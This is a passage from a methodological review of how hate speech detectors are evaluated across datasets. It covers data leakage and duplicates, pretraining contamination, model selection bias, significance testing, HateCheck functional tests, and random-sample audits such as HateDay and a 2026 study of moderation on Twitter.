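| Multi-Target CONAN | 3,639 | 295 |
| YouTube comments | 2,962 | 109 |
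| Implicit Hate Corpus | 617 | 300 |
| CONAN | 405 | 81 |
| ToxiGen | 353 | 170 |

HatEval supplied 37% of the posts in IsHate, so a study that trains on HatEval and tests on IsHate may be testing partly on its own training posts. A study that holds out HatEval but keeps IsHate in training still trains on HatEval posts. The Implicit Hate Corpus supplied only 2% of IsHate's posts but 24% of its implicitly hateful ones, which matter most in a test on implicit hate.

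Hate speech datasets often reuse the same posts. AbuseEval and OLID contain the same tweets, so neither can serve as a held-out dataset for the other. *MetaHate* (Piot, Martín-Rodilla and Parapar, 2024) combined 36 datasets with 1,667,496 entries in total. Removing duplicates left 1,226,202, which is 26% fewer. One of the 36 draws on tweets from the Davidson, Founta, and Waseem and Hovy (2016) datasets. Another merges 18 older datasets, and removing its duplicates reduced it from 842,334 posts to 560,385.

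Copies of posts within a single dataset inflate the in-dataset score that researchers use as a reference. Mu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Data Quality through Simple De-duplication*, looked for such copies in 20 social media datasets. They replaced user names and links with placeholders, then counted the single-character changes needed to turn one post into another. Removing exact and near copies left 79% of Waseem and Hovy's tweets, 82% of OLID and 91% of HatEval. Mu and colleagues set the threshold for near copies at 20. If that means 20 changes, any two tweets shorter than 20 characters count as near copies, so these shares may be somewhat too low.

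They also measured the effect on scores by removing every training post that had a copy in the test data. On one small dataset of rumours, F1 fell from 0.626 to 0.519 without exact copies and to 0.430 without near copies. The effect was much smaller on hate speech, where F1 fell from 0.842 to 0.830 on Waseem and Hovy's tweets, stayed at 0.859 on Founta and rose from 0.782 to 0.802 on HatEval. Copies probably help more with rumours because the text alone gives little indication of whether a rumour is true. The rise on HatEval could be chance, or some of the removed copies may have had conflicting labels.

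### Shared authors and search terms

The best-known case of leakage in this field involves Waseem and Hovy's dataset of tweets. By 2018, two teams had reported F1 scores of 0.93 and 0.94 on it. *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think* (Arango, Pérez and Poblete, 2019) reproduced both results and found that each team had let test tweets influence training.

The first team had learned its word representations from the whole labelled dataset, including the test tweets. When Arango and colleagues learned them from the training tweets alone, macro-F1 fell from 0.931 to 0.731. The second team had made three copies of every hateful tweet before splitting the data. When Arango and colleagues split the data before copying the tweets, macro-F1 fell from 0.945 to 0.796.

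They calculate that, with 15% of the data in the test set, about 38% of the hateful tweets would appear on both sides of the split. This understates the leak, because most hateful tweets would have no copy in the test set. For a hateful entry in the test set, the chance that its other two copies are also there is only 0.15 × 0.15, or about 2%. The other 98% of hateful test entries have a copy in the training data, so a detector could recognize nearly all of them by memorizing that data.

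The corrected detectors still did badly on HatEval, with macro-F1 scores of 0.475 and 0.472, and found only about 13% of the hateful tweets. Arango and colleagues suspected that this was partly because two accounts had written 65% of the hateful training tweets the researchers could recover. Based on the shares they report, a rule that labelled every tweet from one account racist, every tweet from the other sexist, and everything else harmless would have a macro-F1 of about 0.84 over the three classes, although they give 0.87.

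Macro-F1 fell to 0.439 and 0.349 when the tweets were split so that no author appeared in both training and test data. Removing shared authors explains only part of this drop. The account that wrote 96% of the racist tweets was always in the training data, so the hateful test tweets were almost all sexist. Hateful tweets also made up 27% to 32% of the training data but 33%, 59% and 66% of the three test sets.

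To fix this, they limited each author to 250 tweets per class and added hateful tweets from Davidson. The two detectors' macro-F1 on HatEval rose to 0.516 and 0.541. They attribute this to the wider range of authors, but the share of hateful tweets in the training data had also risen from 32% to 42%, and both detectors flagged far more tweets. The second detector's balanced accuracy rose from 0.533 to 0.599, but the first detector's fell from 0.542 to 0.534, so the first detector's gain in macro-F1 came from flagging more tweets.

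Arango and colleagues later published an extended version with tests between English and Spanish. The detectors they examined are long out of date, but it is still hard to rule out that the same users wrote posts in both the training and test data, because most public datasets omit user identifiers. Davidson's team supplied theirs on request, while HatEval's organisers declined, partly for privacy reasons.

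Two datasets can also resemble each other because their builders used similar search terms, which can make the test easier even if no post appears in both. Yin and Zubiaga describe a study in which detectors trained on any of three datasets scored above 0.70 in F1 on the other two, while pairs that included a dataset from outside this group scored around 0.60 or less. They list search terms among the usual explanations for such groupings, along with topic, platform and label definitions. A researcher who has the source dataset's word list can score the detector separately on held-out posts that contain those words and on posts that don't. If the detector does well only on posts that contain them, it has learned little beyond the list.

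### Test posts in a language model's pretraining data

A language model may have processed the test posts in pretraining, before anyone trained or prompted it to detect hate. Commonly used hate speech datasets have been online for years, and companies collect pretraining text from the web.

Researchers can measure this overlap only if the pretraining data is public. Shubeli and colleagues, who found a third to three fifths of the test texts from Davidson, HatEval and HateXplain in one such corpus, used a two-step search:

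1. Search the corpus for the complete text of the post.
2. If there is no match and the post has at least 13 words, search for every run of 13 consecutive words in it. A single hit counts as a match.

The result depends heavily on the length of the run of words. This rule flagged 6% of the test statements from ToxiGen. A rule based on eight words would have flagged about half the texts, mostly because of ordinary English phrases.

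A match doesn't prove that the model memorised anything useful. The corpus may contain the post without its label, and a model may retain nothing from a sentence that occurs once in 3.4 billion documents. Copies with labels are more worrying, and between 0.2% and 0.7% of the test texts also appeared in the models' later training data, mostly in classification exercises that included the answer.

Finding no match doesn't rule out memorisation either. An exact search misses a post if the dataset's builders replaced a user name or corrected the spelling. The post may also be in unpublished training data. Meta has not released LLaMA-3's pretraining data, so outsiders cannot run the search for that model.

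Shubeli and colleagues found that accuracy was not consistently higher on matched posts than on unmatched ones. This doesn't settle whether memorisation affected accuracy, because the two groups also differed in class balance and type of text. Those differences could hide a real effect or create a false one.

Testing on posts that the model is unlikely to have seen is more informative. On ToxiGen, after the researchers removed all matches, the open model OLMo-7B reached a ROC AUC of 0.870, close to its mean of 0.873 on the three older datasets. It therefore does not seem to need exact copies to score this well. The comparison is loose, because ToxiGen's statements may be easier to classify.

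*APEACH* (2022) compares two Korean encoders, KoELECTRA and KcBERT, after training both on BEEP!, a hate speech dataset of comments mainly on celebrity news. KcBERT had already been pretrained on comments about political news. On other comments from BEEP!, KcBERT had an F1 of 0.830 and KoELECTRA 0.792. On posts that crowdworkers wrote for the evaluation, the scores were 0.812 and 0.810. KcBERT's larger lead on BEEP! may have arisen because its pretraining data included some of the same comments, or because pretraining on news comments helped more generally. In either case, a test on BEEP! alone would have overstated its advantage.

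### Choosing a detector by its held-out score

Researchers can also use held-out labels to choose a model without training on them. They save copies of the model, called checkpoints, at many points during training, and try several thresholds, prompts and settings. If they keep the version that scores best on the held-out dataset, part of that score is due to luck.

Suppose ten variants of a detector are equally good, and each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of one point. The chance that a single error is below 1.5 points is 0.933. The chance that all ten are below 1.5 points is 0.933 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 0.50. Half the time, then, the best variant looks at least 1.5 points better than it really is. The average excess grows with the number of variants:

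| Equally good variants tried | Average excess of the best one, in points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 2.5 |

These figures assume that the errors are independent. Errors are partly correlated when variants are tested on the same posts, because an unusually hard test set lowers all their scores. If only a quarter of the error variance is specific to each variant, the excess is half as large.

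The problem is worst when a paper compares the best of many versions of its own method with a single version of an older one. Shubeli and colleagues get a mean of 0.914 by using the best variant for each transfer. The best single rule gets 0.906, and even that rule was the best of several on the test data.

Researchers in domain generalisation, who test models on kinds of data absent from their training, have discussed this problem for years. *HAROOD* (2025), a benchmark for recognising people's activities from sensor data, lists three selection methods from DomainBed, a widely used test suite: validating on data set aside from the training domains, leaving out one training domain at a time, or using the test domain itself. *HAROOD* warns that the last, called oracle selection, leaks information and makes the results too optimistic.

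The usual rule is therefore to select models using source data only. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) set aside 20% of each source domain and kept the checkpoint with the highest average accuracy on those parts. It used no test-domain data for training, validation, tuning or selection. A hate speech researcher would do the same with posts from the source dataset.

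*Moment Alignment* (2025) argues that selecting on data from the test domain is more realistic, because practitioners are unlikely to deploy a model without checking it on at least a few examples from the new setting. It reports results under both methods. The argument is reasonable for a developer who has labels from the test domain, as long as the posts used for selection are separate from those used for the final score. But a model selected this way is no longer source-only.

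Selecting on source data can miss the version that works best on other datasets. *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer* (November 2026) tests this by keeping the training method fixed and varying only how researchers choose its settings. It discusses cases in which the chosen settings failed on the new domain, but its experiments do not isolate the cause, which may be overfitting to the validation data.

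Such failures do not justify using the test labels to choose a model. If source validation leads to a poor choice, the low score is an accurate estimate of what a developer without labels from the new dataset would get. Researchers can look for a better selection rule, but they need fresh data to test it. *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* (2026) partly follows this approach. The researchers developed a rule on one image dataset and fixed two of the rule's settings before 360 training runs on two other datasets. They had not fixed every part of the rule in advance, so they call some of the comparisons exploratory.

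### Random seeds and the sample of test posts

Even with a fair selection procedure, a detector's score varies by chance for two reasons. The random seed used in training determines things like the order in which the model processes its training posts, so two runs with different seeds produce slightly different detectors. The test posts are also only a sample, and another sample from the same platform would give the same detector a different score.

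Using more seeds reduces only the error from random variation between training runs, not the error from having a limited number of test posts. If a test set has 300 hateful posts and a detector finds 70% of them, the standard error of its recall is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 300), or 2.6 points. Twenty more training runs scored on the same 300 posts would not reduce this.

The choice of test statements can cause much more variation than the choice of training seed. When Shubeli and colleagues trained BERT on LLaMA's labels, its ROC AUC had a standard deviation of only 0.001 to 0.002 across three seeds. LLaMA's own ROC AUC on 880 ToxiGen statements had a 95% interval of 0.896 to 0.933, estimated by resampling the statements. The study's significance tests between the two models account only for variation between seeds, as Shubeli and colleagues acknowledge. The seeds capture only part of the variation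 from training, because every run for a given source dataset began from the same BERT checkpoint.

Small differences between seeds or checkpoints can still change a ranking. Mu and colleagues ranked the last five checkpoints of a model before and after removing duplicates, and the order changed on 17 of 19 datasets. They conclude that duplicates undermine published rankings. But on HatEval, the five checkpoints were within 0.9 points of each other and the standard deviation between seeds was about one point, so retraining the model might also have changed the order.

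A paired bootstrap estimates how much a difference between two detectors depends on the sample of test posts. For macro-F1, the steps are:

1. Save the annotators' label and both detectors' labels for each of the n test posts.
2. Compute macro-F1 for each detector on all n posts, and subtract one from the other.
3. Draw n posts at random with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all. Use the same draw for both detectors.
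4. Count the confusion matrix of each detector on the drawn posts, compute both macro-F1 scores again, and record the difference.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 about 10,000 times.
6. Sort the recorded differences and cut off the lowest and highest 2.5%. The remaining range is an approximate 95% interval for the difference.

If the interval excludes zero, the gain is unlikely to be due to the sample of posts alone. Step 4 has to calculate macro-F1 from the confusion matrix each time, because macro-F1 is not an average of scores for individual posts.

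Using the same draw for both detectors matters because they tend to get the same posts right or wrong. An example with accuracy keeps the arithmetic simple. Suppose detector A labels 820 of 1,000 posts correctly and detector B labels 800 correctly, with 40 posts that only A gets right and 20 that only B gets right. The difference is 2 points. Comparing the detectors post by post gives a standard error of about 0.8 points and a 95% interval from 0.5 to 3.5. Treating the two scores as if they came from separate samples gives a standard error of about 1.8 points and an interval from −1.4 to 5.4, which includes zero and makes the same data seem inconclusive.

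The bootstrap can also make a result look too certain. If the test set contains many posts by one author or many near copies, they are not independent evidence, and the researcher should draw whole authors or groups of copies instead of single posts. Very small classes are also a problem. The explicit AbuseEval test set for CADET has only 11 harmless tweets, so a draw would usually contain between 5 and 18 harmless tweets, counting repeats. Repeating the draw more often cannot make those 11 tweets represent the variety of harmless posts on a platform.

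The uncertainty an interval covers also depends on what researchers resample. *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection* resampled training runs instead of test examples, and its intervals don't account for some runs sharing seeds. A researcher could cover both training and test variation by drawing a seed for each detector, as well as a sample of posts, in every round, but three seeds are too few to estimate the variation between runs well.

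### Gains across several datasets

Bootstrapping one dataset estimates how much a gain would vary across other samples of posts from that dataset. It doesn't measure whether the gain would also appear on other datasets, and most studies have too few datasets to test this statistically.

The simplest method is a sign test, which only counts wins. If two detectors are equally likely to win on any dataset, the chance that the first wins on all four datasets is (1/2)⁴ = 0.0625. This is above the customary limit of 0.05, even though no better result is possible with four datasets. If four wins by either detector would have counted as a finding, the probability doubles to 0.125. Five wins out of five give a one-sided p-value of 0.031.

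*Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) uses the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which also accounts for the size of each difference. This does not help with only four datasets, because the test's lowest possible one-sided p-value is also 0.0625.

For example, CADET beat BERT on all four implicit test sets, by 8 to 42 points of hate-class F1. The larger gaps are far too big to be due to chance in which posts were sampled, so CADET is better on those datasets. However, the four wins are limited evidence that it would also beat BERT on a fifth dataset.

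A mean can hide the pattern of wins and losses, as in this invented comparison of macro-F1 scores:

| Held-out dataset | Old detector | New detector | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.69 | −0.01 |
| B | 0.64 | 0.62 | −0.02 |
| C | 0.75 | 0.74 | −0.01 |
| D | 0.58 | 0.57 | −0.01 |
| E | 0.45 | 0.65 | +0.20 |
| **Mean** | **0.624** | **0.654** | **+0.03** |

The new detector has a higher mean score but does worse on four of the five datasets, and the median change is −0.01. A developer whose platform resembles dataset A, B, C or D would be better off with the old detector.

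Dang and colleagues added about 46,000 machine-labelled texts to BERT's training data and tested it on 16 datasets. They report that the overall average rose by 3.6 points, from 71.6 to 75.2. Macro-F1 rose from 49.4 to 78.4 on Davidson but fell on nine of the other 15 datasets. Their label mapping puts most Davidson tweets in the hate class, so a detector that flags more posts can gain a lot there. The plain mean of the 16 scores rises by only 0.8 points, and without Davidson it falls by 1.1. Their overall average is evidently not a plain mean, and may be a score on all the test posts together, which would give large datasets more weight.

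It is also a mistake to treat each result in a pairwise matrix of cross-dataset tests as independent evidence. Shubeli and colleagues' six transfers come from only three source models and three test sets, so each model and each test set appears in two transfers. If one source model happens to be poor, two results suffer, and a test set with many mislabelled posts also affects two results.

Counting all six transfers as independent can greatly overstate the evidence. Six wins out of six would give a one-sided sign-test p-value of 0.016. If the two transfers into each test set always agree, there are only three separate results, and three wins out of three give a p-value of 0.125. The comparison between prompted LLaMA and BERT without adaptation is close to this case, because LLaMA has only one score per test set, which the researchers compare with the scores of two BERT models.

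Averaging the differences for each test set before applying the sign test avoids counting the same posts twice. The three averages still aren't independent, because they share source models, so even the p-value of 0.125 may be too low.

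## Functional tests and representative samples

A detector's average score over academic datasets does not show which kinds of post it gets wrong. Researchers can find out with functional tests, which are sets of short written cases that each probe one ability. The average is also a poor guide to how well the detector works on ordinary posts on a platform, where hate is much rarer than in any of the usual datasets. To measure that, researchers have to label a random sample of everything people posted.

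### How HateCheck works

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) wrote *HateCheck*, the best-known set of functional tests for hate speech detectors. They reviewed earlier research and interviewed people from civil society groups, then listed 29 abilities that a detector should have. They wrote test cases for each ability and had annotators check the cases.

All the cases in one test have the same correct label. Many of the harmless cases are contrasts, which share words with hateful cases but are clearly not hateful. *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023) gives the example of "I hate women", which is hateful, and "I hate pizza", which is not. The other examples in this table are invented.

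| Ability | Hateful case | Harmless contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Telling people from things | I hate women. | I hate pizza. |
| Negation | Immigrants deserve no respect. | I would never say that immigrants deserve no respect. |
| Counter-speech | Women are stupid. | Anyone who posts "women are stupid" should be ashamed. |
| Profanity | Muslims are damn awful. | This traffic is damn awful. |
| Reclaimed slurs | A slur thrown at a stranger | The same slur, used with pride by a member of the group |
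| Swapped groups | I hate women. I hate immigrants. I hate gay people. | None: all versions should get the same label |

Researchers calculate accuracy for each test separately and compare the results of contrasting tests. A detector that flags everything gets 100% on every hateful test and 0% on every harmless one. A detector that does well on hateful profanity but badly on harmless profanity is probably reacting to the swearing. When only the name of the group changes in a sentence, any difference in accuracy must come from that name.

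In 2020, Röttger and colleagues found serious weaknesses in all the models they tested, including two commercial systems. The models reacted too strongly to keywords such as slurs, and they often flagged counter-speech and negated hate.

*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the tests to ten languages, with 27 tests for each language except Mandarin, which has 25. The tests contain 36,582 cases in total, or about 137 per test. The researchers dropped reclaimed slurs because most of the languages have no direct equivalent, so a good result on the multilingual version doesn't show that a detector can handle such slurs.

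### Recent results for language models

Girón and colleagues used HateCheck as one of their outside test sets. The table shows ROC AUC for some of the models they fine-tuned on the Measuring Hate Speech dataset.

| Model | Measuring Hate Speech (own dataset) | HateXplain | HateCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.869 | 0.707 | 0.663 |
| RoBERTa | 0.872 | 0.725 | 0.664 |
| ModernBERT | 0.877 | 0.703 | 0.714 |
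| LLaMA 3, 1 billion parameters | 0.894 | 0.787 | 0.883 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 0.908 | 0.832 | 0.951 |
| Mistral, 24 billion | 0.912 | 0.844 | 0.965 |

The smallest LLaMA model leads BERT by only 2.5 points on the dataset they were trained on, but by 22 points on HateCheck. Testing only on a random split of the training dataset would have made the two models look nearly equal. Without fine-tuning, the eight language models in the study scored between 0.72 and 0.88 on HateCheck when asked directly whether a text was hateful.

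Some of the language models' lead could come from memorizing HateCheck, since it has been online since 2020 and the models are newer. But ModernBERT is also newer and did little better than BERT.

A single ROC AUC for all of HateCheck hides the differences between abilities that functional tests are meant to reveal. Suppose counter-speech makes up 5% of the harmless cases, and a detector scores every counter-speech case as more hateful than every hateful case. This lowers its AUC by only 0.05, so it could still score 0.95. Reporting accuracy for each test would reveal the failure.

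### Why a pass is weaker evidence than a failure

If a detector flags a simple, clearly worded sentence that condemns hate, it will very likely make the same mistake on a real platform. Passing such a test is much weaker evidence of how it will perform there, because real posts can be long, misspelled or ambiguous, and many are replies to something that isn't in the detector's input. Researchers also write functional tests for difficulties they already know about, and a developer can train a detector on similar sentences until it passes.

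High scores on HateCheck do not always carry over to other test sets. Girón and colleagues fine-tuned the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model on posts from Stormfront, and it scored 0.979 on HateCheck but 0.832 on HateXplain and 0.792 on Measuring Hate Speech.

HateCheck's mix of cases is also unrealistic. About 69% of the cases in the English version are hateful, so a detector's precision is far higher on HateCheck than it would be on a platform.

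### Breakdowns by group and style

Researchers can also break down results on ordinary test sets by targeted group or by style of hate. Zhang and colleagues did this for Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier, on HateBenchSet, a collection of 7,838 machine-written texts about 34 groups. F1 was 92.8% for texts about Christians, 73.8% for texts about men and 63.5% for texts about straight people, a gap of 29 points that the overall F1 of 85.5% does not show.

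Some of that gap could come from differences in the share of texts that are hateful, which affects F1 but not recall. Across six broad categories, recall ranged from 73% for sexuality to 85% for religion.

The worst-group score, which is the lowest score for any group, is useful because high scores on other groups can't offset a low score on one. But chance biases it downwards, just as it biases the best score among many equally good detectors upwards. HateBenchSet has about 230 texts per group. If half of them were hateful and true recall were 80% for every group, the highest and lowest measured recall would still differ by about 16 points on average. So some of the 29-point gap in F1 is probably noise, but likely not all of it. A simple check is to find the worst group on one half of the data and measure its score on the other half.

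Zhang and colleagues calculate that estimating a proportion to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 385 samples if the true proportion is 50%, the case that requires the most. For a recall of 80%, about 246 hateful posts would be enough. The table uses the more cautious figure of 385.

| Recall to estimate within 5 points | Posts needed |
|---|---|
| One group | 385 hateful posts |
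| Ten groups, explicit and implicit hate separately | 7,700 hateful posts |
| 34 groups | 13,090 hateful posts |
| All hate in a random sample, at a prevalence of 0.29% | About 133,000 labelled posts |
| One group that receives 10% of the hate in that sample | About 1.3 million labelled posts |

Measuring false alarm rates requires a similar number of harmless posts for each group, but a random sample contains plenty of them. A single test in Multilingual HateCheck has 137 cases on average, which gives a margin of error of up to 8 percentage points. The real margin is wider when a test repeats the same sentences with different group names, because 140 cases covering seven groups contain only 20 different sentences.

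The last two rows of the table show why a random sample is a poor way to study individual groups. Researchers who need a score for each group have to collect or write extra posts about each one, and then the sample no longer matches the platform's mix of posts.

### HateDay: tweets from a single day

For *HATEDAY*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) started with all of the roughly 375 million tweets posted in the 24 hours from 21 September 2022. They removed retweets, then drew 20,000 tweets at random for each of eight languages and four English-speaking countries, 240,000 in all.

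Three annotators labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral, and the majority decided. Before starting, the annotators practised on batches of 100 posts until their agreement passed a set level. All three agreed on 93.4% of the tweets, but most tweets are obviously neutral, which inflates the agreement rate.

On average, 0.7% of the tweets were hateful. The share ranged from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India. Offensive tweets were between 2.5 and 19 times as common as hateful ones, depending on the language.

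The researchers scored detectors by average precision because it suits data with very few positives. They tested each detector on HateDay, on a sample of the existing academic datasets for the same language, and on HateCheck where a version existed. Google's Perspective tool was usually the best detector on HateDay. These are its scores, in per cent:

| Language | Academic datasets | HateCheck | HateDay |
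|---|---|---|---|
| French | 40.1 | 96.9 | 37.7 |
| Spanish | 50.9 | 96.0 | 34.1 |
| German | 53.6 | 96.0 | 18.8 |
| Portuguese | 30.9 | 94.6 | 14.5 |
| Indonesian | 65.5 | No version | 11.1 |
| Arabic | 18.7 | 89.6 | 10.2 |
| English | 58.9 | 95.1 | 10.1 |
| Turkish (not officially supported) | 31.4 | No version | 6.5 |

Across all detectors, languages and countries, mean average precision was 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on academic datasets and 9.4% on HateDay. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that the usual tests greatly overestimate real-world performance.

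The conclusion is right about precision, which determines how many harmless posts a platform would remove. But the three averages exaggerate how much worse the detectors are at recognising hate, because average precision also falls when hate is rarer in the dataset. A random ranking would score about 69% on the English HateCheck and 0.7% on HateDay, so the detectors' 9.4% on HateDay is about 13 times the random score.

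Another result suggests that the ranking was fairly good. For most languages and countries, the top 1% of tweets by score contained 20% to 40% of the hate, and the top 10% contained 70% to 90%. Taking the middle of each range and joining the points with straight lines gives a ROC AUC of about 0.86. Turkish was much worse, with only 40% of the hate in the top 10%. The 0.86 is not comparable with the same score on a dataset collected by keyword, because most of the harmless tweets in a random sample are easy to tell from hate.

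The academic scores may also be too high for some open-source detectors, because the academic test data came from all the existing datasets for a language and could include posts a detector was trained on. This might explain why the best open-source detector for Indonesian scored 90.2% on academic data and 3.5% on HateDay.

Many of the false alarms were offensive tweets that did not target a group. These made up about a third of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample. Other false alarms quoted hate speech or were replies that nobody could judge without the original tweet. Political and gender-based hate was over-represented among the hateful tweets that detectors missed.

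Tonneau and colleagues link these misses to the topics that academic datasets cover. Detectors tended to do better when the groups attacked in tweets more closely matched the groups researchers had studied (a correlation of 0.76 across twelve samples). Performance did not correlate significantly with the number of labelled posts available. But twelve samples are few, and prevalence could account for part of the 0.76, since average precision tends to be higher where hate is more common.

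### The 2026 audit of Twitter

*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation on Twitter* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) used a larger sample of tweets from the same day. For each of the same languages and countries, the researchers drew 30,000 tweets at random and another 15,000 with probability proportional to the likes, replies and shares each tweet received in its first ten minutes, for a total of 540,000. Annotators applied Twitter's policy at the time, and the lead author reviewed every tweet that at least one annotator had called hateful.

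In the random samples for the eight languages, 706 of 240,000 tweets were hateful, or 0.29%. (An earlier version of the study gave 0.42%.) The rate is lower than in HateDay mainly because the definition is narrower. HateDay counted attacks on political groups, which Twitter's policy did not protect. These attacks made up 66% of the hate in HateDay's German sample, and the German rate fell from 1.0% to 0.25%. The two studies share authors and annotations, so the second is not an independent replication of the first.

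Five months later, about 80% of the hateful tweets were still online. The researchers tested widely used public detectors, without further training, to find out whether better detection would have helped. The table shows the best trained detector for each language, which was always Perspective.

| Language | Hateful tweets among 30,000 | Prevalence | Average precision | Times better than a random ranking |
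|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 181 | 0.60% | 0.31 | 51 |
| Turkish | 151 | 0.50% | 0.02 | 4 |
| Spanish | 97 | 0.32% | 0.28 | 87 |
| Arabic | 76 | 0.25% | 0.08 | 32 |
| German | 74 | 0.25% | 0.12 | 49 |
| English | 58 | 0.19% | 0.11 | 57 |
| Indonesian | 37 | 0.12% | 0.08 | 65 |
| Portuguese | 32 | 0.11% | 0.21 | 197 |

The last column is average precision divided by prevalence. Portuguese scores far higher than French on this measure, although French has the higher average precision. The Portuguese figure is very uncertain because it is based on only 32 hateful tweets.

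No threshold gave both high precision and high recall in any language. The researchers also prompted GPT-5.1, a large OpenAI model from 2025, to label each tweet. It found much of the hate, but with very low precision. They plotted its precision and recall for each language but didn't list the exact figures.

The prompt may have contributed to the low precision. It had GPT-5.1 count subtle or implicit negativity towards a group as hate speech, and it listed caste, age and disability among the protected characteristics. The annotators' definition required a direct attack or the promotion of violence, and its list of protected characteristics did not include those three. Some of GPT-5.1's false alarms could therefore be correct under the prompt's definition. A test with the annotators' instructions would show how many, and newer models might also do better.

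Very low prevalence is a problem for any detector that acts alone. If 0.29% of tweets are hateful and a detector finds 90% of them, it can wrongly flag no more than 0.26% of harmless tweets, or about one in 380, if at least half of its flags are to be correct.

### How many posts a reviewer reads per true case

Detectors are more useful for deciding which posts people should review. In the 2026 audit, about half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% by score. The number of tweets a reviewer must read to find one hateful tweet is

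share of all tweets read / (share of hate found × prevalence)

For the audit, this is 0.032 / (0.5 × 0.0029), or about 22. The table adds the middle of the ranges from HateDay.

| Sample | Tweets reviewed | Share of hate found | Tweets read per hateful tweet |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateDay, 0.7% hateful | Random order | | 143 |
| | Top 1% by score | About 30% | 5 |
| | Top 10% by score | About 80% | 18 |
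| 2026 audit, 0.29% hateful | Random order | | 340 |
| | Top 3.2% by score | About 50% | 22 |

In the audit, sorting tweets by score reduces the number read per hateful tweet found from 340 to 22. If 42% of the tweets were hateful, as in HatEval, a detector with the same error rates would reduce that number to about 1.1.

Tonneau and colleagues assume that three people review each tweet and that each person reviews 100 tweets an hour. Finding one hateful tweet then takes 66 reviews, or 40 minutes of work.

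They simulated such a system for Twitter, with reviewers starting from tweets that had both a high hate score and high early engagement. With the number of moderators Twitter reported in 2023, the system would have prevented about a quarter of the engagement with hateful tweets, on average over six languages. Preventing 80% of this engagement in all eight languages would cost 7.9% of annual revenue, while reviewing 80% of hateful tweets would cost 16.6%. Engagement is cheaper to reduce because two thirds of hateful tweets got no engagement in the first ten minutes, while 11% got 80% of the total.

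The researchers conclude that full automation would either remove many harmless tweets or miss much of the hate, but that human review with AI sorting is affordable. They compare the cost of this review with the largest fines that regulators can impose, which are 6% of revenue in the EU and 10% in the UK. The overall cost, 7.9% of revenue, is above the EU limit and not significantly below the UK one. The cost is only 1.3% for English alone and 0.8% for French and German together, so the conclusion that review is affordable is much firmer for the languages most relevant to those regulators.

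The cost estimates are sensitive to the assumptions. In an earlier version of the study, the estimated cost was 2.9% of revenue for preventing 80% of engagement and 60.6% for reviewing 80% of hateful tweets. Using one reviewer per tweet instead of three lowers the latest estimates to 2.6% and 5.5%.

The simulation is also optimistic because it uses engagement in the first ten minutes both to choose which tweets to review and to measure how much engagement the review prevents. A real system can prevent only later engagement, so the same number of reviewers would prevent less if early engagement is an imperfect guide to it.

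### Forms of hate that did not exist yet

Researchers cannot write a functional test for a code word that nobody has invented, but they can test some of the abilities a detector would need to recognise one. For example, they could put a made-up group name into familiar sentences, or respell a slur in a way not found in the training data. Success would show that the detector can use the rest of the sentence, but not that it could understand a new meme or an allusion to future events. Once a new expression is known, researchers can write test cases for it within days, but these won't show how common the expression is.

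A random sample can contain forms of hate that no researcher thought of, as long as they were already in use that day and the annotators understood them. But it may miss rare forms. If one tweet in a million uses a new code word, a sample of 30,000 has only a 3% chance of including it. HateDay's tweets also all date from September 2022, so they are later posts for a detector trained before then but several years old for GPT-5.1. To follow new forms of hate, researchers would have to draw and label new samples regularly, and Tonneau and colleagues warn that platforms are giving researchers less and less access to the necessary data.

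A low score on a new topic can also result from a change in the definition of hate speech rather than from the topic's novelty. Zhang and colleagues tested detectors on a benchmark of hate about topics that emerged after the older datasets, including masks, vaccines, the 2021 attack on the US Capitol and the war in Ukraine. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, had an F1 of 85.5% on anti-Asian hate but 39.0% on hate about masks. The model is newer than the pandemic, so the topic was probably not new to it. An attack on people who wear masks doesn't target a race, religion or similar characteristic, so it would not be hate speech under many definitions.

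Zhang and colleagues say several commercial models scored low because they missed hate, but one of their examples contradicts their results table. They report that Gemini 2.5 Flash found only 1% of the hate about the Capitol attack. With a recall of 1%, F1 for the hate class cannot exceed 2%, yet the table lists 41.4%.

They also generated 540 labelled examples on these topics and used them to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model, which raised its overall F1 from 61.0% to 76.7%. Developers can evidently update a detector with little data once they know which topics to cover. After that, those topics are no longer unseen, so testing the detector on unseen topics requires posts about newer ones.

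## What to report so that a generalisation claim can be checked

Many papers leave out details that readers need to check their claims. In 2024, Opitz read 42 overview papers from SemEval, the annual competition series that HatEval was part of. Only 10 (23.8%) gave a formula for their metric. Opitz reports that 10.9% gave a sensible argument for their choice of metric, but this is probably a misprint for 11.9%, or five papers. Another 14.3% gave a weak argument and 73.8% gave none or a stock phrase such as "As is standard", so 11.9% would bring the total to 100%.

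*A Survey of Machine Learning Models and Datasets for the Multi-label Classification* (2025) found that hate speech papers often lack definitions, that some barely describe how annotators worked, and that some adapt metrics without explaining how.

Six cross-dataset studies from 2026 do better on some points. This table covers their descriptions of data and methods and their main results tables, but not their supplements, which may contain more. Six studies are too few to represent the field.

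| Study | Main score | Formula | Label mapping | Hate share of each test set | Recall for both classes on held-out data | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shubeli and colleagues | ROC AUC | Not needed | Yes | Yes | No | Three seeds, spread for some methods |
| Dang and colleagues | Macro-F1 | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Ren and colleagues | Macro-F1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Three runs, for some experiments |
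| Zhang and colleagues | F1 | No | In part | No | No | Five seeds, for their own models |
| Bokaei and colleagues | Macro-F1 | No | Yes | Yes | No | Five seeds |
| Girón and colleagues | ROC AUC | Not needed | In part | No | No | No |

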